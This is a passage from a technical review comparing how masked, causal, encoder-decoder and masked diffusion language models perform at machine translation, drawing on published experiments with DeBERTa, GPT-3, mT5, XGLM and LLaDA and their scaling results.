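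BLEU isn't comparable across target languages, so those 9 or 10 points don't measure the effect of having less text. But if a larger model could make up for the missing Romanian text, the gap should still have shrunk, and in points it didn't. Relative to the French score, the Romanian score did rise, from half at 760 million parameters to 73% at 175 billion.

In Google's experiment with small versions of PaLM, removing translations from the training text did much less harm at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion. This does not necessarily contradict the GPT-3 results, because the PaLM models still had plenty of monolingual text in the languages concerned, whereas GPT-3 had little Romanian of any kind. A larger model may be better at matching words between languages without parallel text, yet still have trouble writing words that were rare in its training text.

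### Understanding and factual questions

On English tests, DeBERTa's performance relative to GPT-3 depended heavily on the task. The table compares scores on SuperGLUE, where the model chooses an answer, with the average score on three sets of factual questions, which the model has to answer from memory. All scores are with one example in the prompt.

| Parameters, DeBERTa and GPT-3 | SuperGLUE: DeBERTa | SuperGLUE: GPT-3 | Factual questions: DeBERTa | Factual questions: GPT-3 |
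|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion, 125 million | 51.1 | 54.4 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 billion, 350 million | 57.6 | 55.1 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 0.9 billion, 760 million | 64.9 | 56.7 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| 1.5 billion, 1.3 billion | 68.4 | 57.8 | 7.3 | 13.7 |

DeBERTa gained 4.4 points per doubling on SuperGLUE and GPT-3 gained 1.0, which took DeBERTa from 3 points behind to nearly 11 ahead.

Results on the factual questions are much more like those in translation. From the smallest size to the largest, DeBERTa achieved 16%, 24%, 60% and 54% of GPT-3's score on the questions, and 16%, 26%, 60% and 67% in translation. The questions are in English, so a shortage of non-English text can't explain DeBERTa's results on them. Much of its catching up in translation may reflect a growing ability to write answers from memory. The two sets of results differ much only at the largest size, where DeBERTa kept improving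 in translation but hardly improved on the questions.

Masked models don't necessarily catch up with causal models as they grow when both are trained on the same text. In the Ettin models trained by Weller and colleagues, the masked model's score on the TriviaQA quiz fell from 35% of its causal partner's at 0.4 billion parameters to 26% at 1 billion, while DeBERTa's rose from 29% of GPT-3's at 0.4 billion to 54% at 1.5 billion. The tests differed, since the Ettin models had no examples in the prompt, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that size alone explains DeBERTa's progress, and the larger corpus may have contributed.

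### Translation systems trained on identical pairs

In *Examining Scaling and Transfer of Language Model Architectures for Machine Translation*, Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) removed differences in data by training every system on the same sentence pairs. These were dedicated translation systems with no pretraining, and none was a masked model. They differed in how they processed the source sentence and in what they were trained to predict.

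An encoder-decoder has one stack of layers for reading the source and another for writing the translation, while a prefix language model uses a single stack for both. In either design, each source word can draw on the words before and after it, whereas a causal model reads only from left to right. In "Die Bank im Park ist alt" (the bench in the park is old), "Bank" could mean a bench or a financial institution. A causal model processes "Bank" before it reaches "Park", although it has read the whole sentence before it starts translating.

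The ordinary causal model also had to predict the source sentence, so its loss had an extra term:

causal loss = − log P(source) − log P(translation | source)

The other designs used only the second term. The researchers also trained a causal model with just that term, which separates the effect of reading direction from the effect of predicting the source.

They built encoder-decoders with between 1 and 26 layers in each half, then made the other designs deeper or wider to match their parameter counts. The training sets included 41 million English-French pairs, 26 million English-Chinese pairs and 2 billion English-German pairs from the web. For each design they fitted the equation

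L(N) = α × (N₀ / N)^p + L∞

Here the loss depends only on the number of parameters, N, relative to a fixed reference size, N₀. The exponent p describes how quickly the loss falls as N grows, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes. Two designs with similar L∞ can have very different losses at small sizes and still reach similar losses at large ones.

The gap between designs was largest in small models and narrowed as they grew. Prefix models and encoder-decoders ended up with similar quality, followed by the causal model that predicted only translations. The ordinary causal model also improved with size but remained clearly behind. Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern with the 2 billion web pairs, so limited data wasn't the only cause. They warn that comparing designs at only one size can mislead, because a design that helps a small model may make little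 difference to a large one.

They also trained a version of each design with about 412 million parameters on pairs between English and many other languages. The table gives average BLEU scores for the deeper versions of the single-stack models.

| Design | Reads the source | Predicts | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | Both directions | Translation | 29.2 | 33.1 |
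| Prefix language model | Both directions | Translation | 28.8 | 32.4 |
| Causal, without source prediction | Left to right | Translation | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| Causal | Left to right | Source and translation | 21.7 | 24.7 |

The second and third rows differ only in how the model reads the source. Reading it in both directions added 0.5 points when translating out of English and 1.0 when translating into English. Predicting the source lowered scores by 6.5 and 6.7 points, respectively. The ordinary causal model did worst in languages with fewer than 100,000 pairs, where it scored about 13 points below the encoder-decoder.

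The prefix model, which reads in both directions, had a larger advantage over the ordinary causal model when translating between languages for which the models had seen no direct pairs, such as French and German. The prefix model answered in the right language 41% of the time and the ordinary causal model 26%. The causal model that predicted only translations did so 40% of the time, so most of this difference also came from predicting the source text.

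These drawbacks don't carry over directly to GPT-3. In a translation system, one sentence is designated as the source, and any capacity used to predict it is unavailable for the translation. A causal model's pretraining text isn't divided into source and translation, and the model learns German by predicting it.

The reading result is more relevant to DeBERTa, which can also use the words on both sides of each source word. If the effect is similar in a pretrained model, it gives DeBERTa a small advantage that shrinks as the models get larger, so other factors must cause its deficit in translation.

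### Pretrained models since 2025

In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google (2025) later extended the comparison to pretrained models. They trained encoder-decoders and causal models on the same 1.6 trillion tokens, at five sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The encoder-decoder read the first 1,024 tokens of each passage in both directions and predicted the next 1,024. It therefore learned from half as many predictions as the causal model, which predicted the whole passage.

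The table gives average scores on prompts that included examples, before and after the researchers fine-tuned the models on more than 1,800 tasks. The tests mostly covered reasoning and knowledge in English, but they also included translation between English and German and between English and Chinese.

| Parameters | Pretrained: encoder-decoder | Pretrained: causal | Fine-tuned: encoder-decoder | Fine-tuned: causal |
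|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 26.5 | 26.2 | 31.2 | 30.1 |
| 1 billion | 27.8 | 32.8 | 47.3 | 41.6 |
| 2 billion | 30.9 | 35.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| 4 billion | 30.0 | 38.8 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| 8 billion | 35.1 | 43.4 | 61.3 | 59.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the causal model's lead on the tests grew from zero to more than 8 points, even though the gap in how well the models predicted text narrowed with more computation. The encoder-decoder with 8 billion parameters predicted text about as well as the causal model with 4 billion, but it scored 35.1 on the tests and the causal model scored 38.8. After fine-tuning, neither design had a consistent lead.

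The researchers suspect that the causal models did better at first because answering a prompt closely resembles their training, not because they were more capable. If that is right, a gap measured with prompts can grow as models get larger even when their underlying abilities don't diverge. The same could apply to DeBERTa, whose translation scores all come from prompts whose format differs from its training.

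Letting the causal models read the prompt in both directions during fine-tuning raised their scores without examples by 3.8 points at 150 million parameters, 2.3 at 2 billion and 4.8 at 8 billion. The benefit didn't fade with size as it had in the translation systems, perhaps because most of these tests depend more on understanding a question or passage.

Fine-tuning each version of DeBERTa and a causal model of similar size on the same translations would show how much of the gap comes from prompting. GPT-3's weights aren't public, so researchers would need a substitute such as OPT, the open replication that Samuel used for some other comparisons.

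## mT5 and masked diffusion models: masked training on many languages

DeBERTa was trained with a masked objective and on very little non-English text, so either could explain its weak translations. Google also trained mT5 with a masked objective, span corruption, but used mC4, a collection of web pages in about 100 languages. According to its developers, about 6% of the text mT5 processed was English. Its non-English share was about 94%, compared with 67% for XGLM, 7% for GPT-3 and probably less than 1% for DeBERTa.

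mT5 is an encoder-decoder. In training it read passages with several short stretches missing and wrote out those stretches, so it practised writing, but only a few words at a time.

### Getting whole sentences out of mT5

Patel, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners*, prompted the 3.7-billion-parameter version of mT5 to translate. Their prompts contained an instruction and two worked examples, and left a gap where the translation should go. With one example instead of two, such a prompt looks like this:

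```
Translate German to English.
German: Das Fenster ist offen.
English: The window is open.
German: Der alte Hund schläft unter dem Tisch.
English: ____
```

mT5 often translated only the beginning of the sentence. Given a Russian sentence about an engraver who emigrated, it wrote "In 1956, Slanya moved to Sweden and became..." and stopped. The researchers' remedy, sequential autoregressive prompting, asks for the missing text repeatedly:

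1. mT5 fills the gap. Suppose it writes "The old dog".
2. The program keeps the first word, "The", and discards the rest.
3. It adds that word to the prompt, so the last line becomes "English: The ____", and asks again.

The process ends when mT5 produces the stop marker that closed each example. With this method, mT5 finished the sentence about the engraver, although it turned "chief engraver" into "chief engraved worker". Samuel later used much the same method to generate text with DeBERTa.

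Patel and colleagues compared three ways of using mT5's answers on FLORES-101. The scores are in spBLEU, the BLEU variant that Lin and colleagues used for XGLM.

| What the program keeps | English to Russian | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer only | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| Every answer in full, joined together | 9.3 | 17.9 |
| The first word of every answer | 20.1 | 26.9 |

Keeping whole answers worked less well because their quality dropped after the first word. The English-to-Russian translation score rose tenfold with no change to the model's weights, so a masked model's score can depend heavily on how researchers generate text from it. DeBERTa's low scores might also have improved with a better generation method.

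The method is slow because a 14-word translation takes 14 complete runs of the model. Patel and colleagues consider that too much computation for practical use on long texts.

### mT5 against XGLM and GPT-3

In the main test, the researchers repeated Lin and colleagues' comparison in all 182 directions between 14 languages. mT5 had about half as many parameters as XGLM (7.5 billion) and GPT-3 (6.7 billion), and it received two examples while they received 32. The low-resource languages in the table are Hindi, Burmese and Tamil.

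| Directions | Number | GPT-3 | XGLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between high-resource languages | 110 | 8.1 | 15.3 | 14.5 |
| From low-resource to high-resource | 33 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| From high-resource to low-resource | 33 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Between low-resource languages | 6 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| All | 182 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 12.3 |

mT5 matched XGLM overall, but not in translation to and from English. XGLM averaged 28.5 into English and 21.1 out of it, while mT5 averaged 25.8 and 17.9. Of the 26 directions that involve English, mT5 was ahead in only four: from Hindi, Burmese and Tamil into English, and from English into Tamil. It made up the difference in the other 156 directions, where it averaged about 10.7 and XGLM about 10.1.

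XGLM did surprisingly badly in some of those 156 directions. It scored 41.1 from Catalan into English and 24.2 from English into Russian, so it could evidently translate out of Catalan and into Russian. Yet it scored only 3.3 from Catalan into Russian, while mT5 scored 14.0. XGLM may have produced text in the wrong language there. If so, part of mT5's advantage came from following the prompt, not from greater ability in the languages.

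### Examples that mT5 wrote itself

Without examples, mT5 scored 0.4 from English to Russian and 4.6 from Russian to English. Patel and colleagues then had it produce its own examples. mT5 translated 100 sentences. The program discarded answers in the wrong language and used a small version of mT5 to rank the rest by how closely their meaning matched the original. The best translations became examples in new prompts, and the cycle ran four times. For the final test, the program translated each sentence with four different prompts and chose the best result in the same way.

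This raised the scores to 21.2 and 27.9, and the average over all 182 directions to 13.2, higher than with two human translations. The paper calls the method zero-shot because no human supplied a translation, although the final prompts contain examples. mT5 must have learned the correspondence between English and Russian during pretraining, since it could not have learned it from this procedure.

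Because models usually translate better into English than out of it, the researchers also had mT5 translate Russian sentences into English, then swapped the two sides to get English-Russian examples. For Russian to Chinese, they built the examples by way of English, which raised the score from 5.8 to 8.3.

On the WMT 2014 French test, mT5 scored 29.8 BLEU from English to French and 31.4 from French to English, using examples it had generated itself. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had scored 30.0 and 31.8 with a similar procedure and the same BLEU settings. Choosing among 16 prompts for each sentence raised mT5's scores somewhat. In the Russian tests, using 16 prompts instead of one added 0.9 points from English and 2.3 into English.

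### Objective and training text side by side

Together with DeBERTa, these models cover the four combinations of objective and training text. The scores are spBLEU averages on FLORES-101 over the 13 languages other than English.

| | Mostly English text | Multilingual text |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | GPT-3: 18.9 into English, 9.9 out | XGLM: 28.5 into English, 21.1 out |
| Masked | DeBERTa: not tested on FLORES-101 | mT5: 25.8 into English, 17.9 out |

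XGLM outscored GPT-3 by an average of 9.6 points when translating into English and 11.2 when translating out of it. XGLM and mT5 were both multilingual but had different training objectives, and their scores differed by only about 3 points in each direction. mT5 was also the smaller model. Training text therefore seems to matter more than the objective. But the averages exaggerate the importance of training text because they include many languages that were very rare in GPT-3's corpus. GPT-3 beat both multilingual models when translating French and German into English.

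DeBERTa's scores come from different test sets and a different form of BLEU, so they don't belong in the table. It is fairer to compare each model's scores out of English with its own scores into English. In French and German, mT5's average score out of English was 81% of its average score into English. The ratio was 32% for DeBERTa with one example and 62% for a GPT-3 model of similar size on the same test. A masked model can evidently translate into a foreign language nearly as well as from it if it has trained on enough text in that language.

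The four models can't settle the matter because they differ in size, tokeniser, prompt and amount of training text. XGLM's software separated the languages on each page, so its corpus may have contained fewer translations than mT5's. The masked row also combines two designs. DeBERTa is a single stack of layers that fills in individual tokens, whereas mT5 has a separate decoder trained to write short passages. Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues trained translation systems on identical pairs and found that having a separate encoder and decoder was itself a small advantage. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that reading in both directions explains mT5's performance.

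T5 v1.1 would be a much better comparison for mT5 than DeBERTa, because Google trained it with the same design and settings as mT5 but on the mainly English C4. Patel and colleagues didn't test its translation because it responded poorly to prompts that had only one gap and were of other lengths than its training passages, which were 512 tokens long and had several gaps. mT5 had trained on similar passages but had no such trouble. The researchers suspect the difference comes from how long Google trained each model, or which saved copy it released, rather than from the languages. They say T5 v1.1 can still work with prompts of exactly 512 tokens, so a direct comparison is possible.

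### How masked diffusion models write

mT5 and DeBERTa are small by current standards, but a newer kind of masked model has reached far larger sizes. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe masked diffusion models, which learn to turn a completely hidden text into a readable one in several steps. LLaDA, one of the best known, comes in versions with 8 to 100 billion parameters. Dream has 7 billion.

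Training closely resembles BERT's, except that the share of hidden tokens varies. For each text, the program draws a rate r at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. With M as the set of hidden positions,

masked diffusion loss = − (1/r) × Σ (t in M) log P(wₜ | the text with M hidden)

Varying the masking rate r gives the model training that DeBERTa lacked in predicting a whole missing sentence. With a fixed rate of 15%, the chance that all seven words of "The old dog sleeps under the table" are masked is 0.15⁷, or about two in a million. When r is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance is 1 in 8. But a high r also hides most of the German sentence beside it. When the whole English sentence is masked, only a ninth of the German words remain visible on average. A causal model, by contrast, has the full German sentence available every time it predicts the English.

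To translate, the program places a row of blanks after the source sentence. The model predicts every blank at once, the program keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and the model predicts the remaining blanks again. It might fill in "dog" and "table" before the first word. Because one pass can fill several blanks, some diffusion models produce thousands of tokens per second. But words chosen in the same pass can clash, as in Kuleshov and colleagues' example "she sell". The basic method can't correct such mistakes, but newer versions can hide a word again and replace it.

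### Choosing the length in advance

A causal model stops when it predicts an end marker, but the basic masked diffusion method needs the number of blanks before it starts, when the length of the translation is still unknown. Many current models reduce this problem by writing blocks of 16 to 256 tokens from left to right, with diffusion inside each block.

Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Adaptive Decoding for Masked Diffusion Machine Translation*, studied what happens when a single row of blanks has to hold the whole translation. The usual way to choose the number of blanks is to multiply the length of the source by a fixed ratio. With the five blanks this method gave for a Chinese translation of the instruction "Tap Reset Now.", LLaDA left out the verb, but it included the verb when given six.

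Their method, Entropy-Valley, tries up to five lengths for each sentence. For each length L, the model makes one pass over a row consisting only of blanks, and the program measures the average uncertainty of its predictions:

average uncertainty = (1/(L − 1)) × Σᵢ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = − Σ p log p

The inner sum runs over all the tokens that could fill blank i, and p is the probability of each. The last blank doesn't count because it holds the end marker. The program chooses the length with the lowest average and then produces the translation in 32 passes. In English-to-Chinese translation, this raised the share of surviving placeholders (such as a code standing for a company's name) from 67% to 89%.

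Too many blanks can also be a problem. In *TRAC*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that translations between English and Chinese used only 12% to 22% of a standard row of 128 blanks. Their model could end a translation early, so the extra blanks mainly wasted computation. Estimating the length from the source and accepting stable predictions sooner roughly doubled the speed and lowered the average COMET score by only 0.02 points.

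### LLaDA against a causal model

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA and Llama 3, a causal model of equal size, on 200,000 sentence pairs for each translation direction. They tested both models on news and other text from WMT 2022. The table gives COMET scores averaged over three training runs. For the last LLaDA column, the researchers gave the model the length of the human translation, which a real system wouldn't have.

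| Direction | LLaDA, fixed ratio | LLaDA, Entropy-Valley | LLaDA, human length | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 83.5 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Chinese to English | 82.7 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| English to German | 71.7 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 81.2 |

With Entropy-Valley, LLaDA matched the causal model from English to Chinese and did slightly better from Chinese to English. Masked training therefore doesn't by itself prevent good translation, at least after fine-tuning.

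In German, however, LLaDA trailed by 8.8 points, and by 7.4 even with the ideal length. The number of passes accounts for part of this gap. When Zhan and colleagues allowed 128 passes in one of the runs, LLaDA's German score rose to 75.2, or 77.6 with the human length, while its Chinese scores barely changed. German translations typically needed 1.48 tokens for each token of English, compared with 0.80 for Chinese, so with 32 passes LLaDA had to fill more blanks in each pass.

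The high German figure also suggests that LLaDA's tokeniser splits German words into many pieces, as a tokeniser built from text with little German would. A lack of German in pretraining could explain the rest of the gap, but the experiment didn't test this. Llama 3 and LLaDA had the same fine-tuning data but different pretraining corpora.

The order in which LLaDA filled the blanks affected its score less than the number of blanks did. When the number of blanks matched the length of the human translation, LLaDA scored 86.0 from English to Chinese if it filled the most certain blanks first and 85.1 if it worked strictly from left to right. DeBERTa also had to write from left to right, and this result makes it less likely that the order alone lowered its scores much. However, LLaDA was trained with far more of the text hidden than DeBERTa was.

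Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Dream and DiffuLLaMA, two masked diffusion models that began as causal models. Dream started from Qwen2.5, and DiffuLLaMA started from Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text. All of these scores use the length of the human translation, so mistakes in choosing the length don't affect the comparison.

| Model | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | English to German |
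|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.1 | 85.2 | 73.8 |
| Dream | 84.1 | 84.9 | 72.7 |
| DiffuLLaMA | 73.9 | 82.6 | 69.1 |

DiffuLLaMA was 12.2 points behind LLaDA when translating into Chinese but only 2.6 behind when translating from Chinese into English. GPT-3 and other causal models were also weaker at writing languages that were scarce in their training text. Zhan and colleagues caution that the three models differ in several ways, and they think DiffuLLaMA's tokeniser, with only 32,000 entries, may cover Chinese poorly.

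### Training on the same text many times

DeBERTa was trained for about 35 passes over its corpus, and Samuel suggested that masked models benefit more from repetition than causal ones do. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) later tested this for masked diffusion in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. They trained 100 causal and 100 masked diffusion models, with up to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 to 100 million tokens of English web text repeated up to 800 times.

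Repeated text was about as useful as new text for 4 passes in causal models and for about 100 passes in masked diffusion models. With 100 million tokens, the best causal model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes and got worse with further training. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. After a single pass with the computation recommended for each kind of model, the diffusion model had a much higher loss, 10.65 compared with 7.07 for the causal model.

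The researchers summarised the value of E passes with an equation:

equivalent passes over new text = 1 + R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

R describes how slowly text loses its value for training as it is repeated. R was about 31 for causal models and 494 for diffusion models. According to the equation, DeBERTa's 35 passes were equivalent to about 22 passes over new text with the causal value and 34 with the diffusion value. If DeBERTa behaved like a diffusion model, repeated text was almost as useful to it as new text.

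The diffusion models' advantage over causal models may not extend to DeBERTa, because it probably comes from the variety of prediction tasks that random masking creates. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained causal models to predict the same text in 16 different orders, their loss came close to that of the diffusion models. DeBERTa's lower and steadier masking rate provides less variety. The study also used only English and didn't test translation, so its results may not apply to the small amount of Romanian in DeBERTa's corpus.

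The same difference appeared in a smaller experiment. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one causal model and one masked diffusion model for 20,000 steps on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. The causal model performed best after 14,000 steps, or about four and a half passes through the text. The diffusion model was still improving when training ended, after about six and a half passes.

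The diffusion model's stories were also more varied. Among 1,000 stories from each model, 93% of the diffusion model's had a unique five-word opening, compared with 3% of the causal model's, but the diffusion model made more grammatical mistakes. Vicentino suggests that causal models suit tasks such as translation, where fluency matters more than variety, but did not test any such tasks. The evidence is also thin because the models differed in size, with 163 million parameters in the diffusion model and 124 million in the causal one, and each was trained only once. Their losses measure different things, so comparing them can't show which model was better.

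### Multilingual text in masked diffusion models

No published study appears to have varied the multilingual share of a masked diffusion model's pretraining text while keeping everything else the same. Foroutan and colleagues did this for causal models. In one experiment, they trained 3-billion-parameter models on 1,834 languages, excluding English, and varied the share of the rarest ones from 6% to 33%. They report that related languages with plenty of text, such as German and French, still improved the models' English. Nobody knows whether masked diffusion models benefit in the same way.

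*Diffutron* (2026) presents a masked diffusion model for Turkish that starts from a multilingual masked model, because modern masked models trained specifically on Turkish were lacking. The paper shows that developers can adapt a multilingual model to Turkish, but it does not show how much Turkish text the multilingual model needed in its original training.

NVIDIA trained its Nemotron Diffusion models, which have 3 to 35 billion parameters, with both causal and masked objectives, and the same model can write either one token at a time or by filling in blanks. Comparing its translations from the two methods would show the effect of the writing method while keeping the training text the same. It wouldn't show which objective helps a model learn more about foreign languages, because both shaped the same weights.
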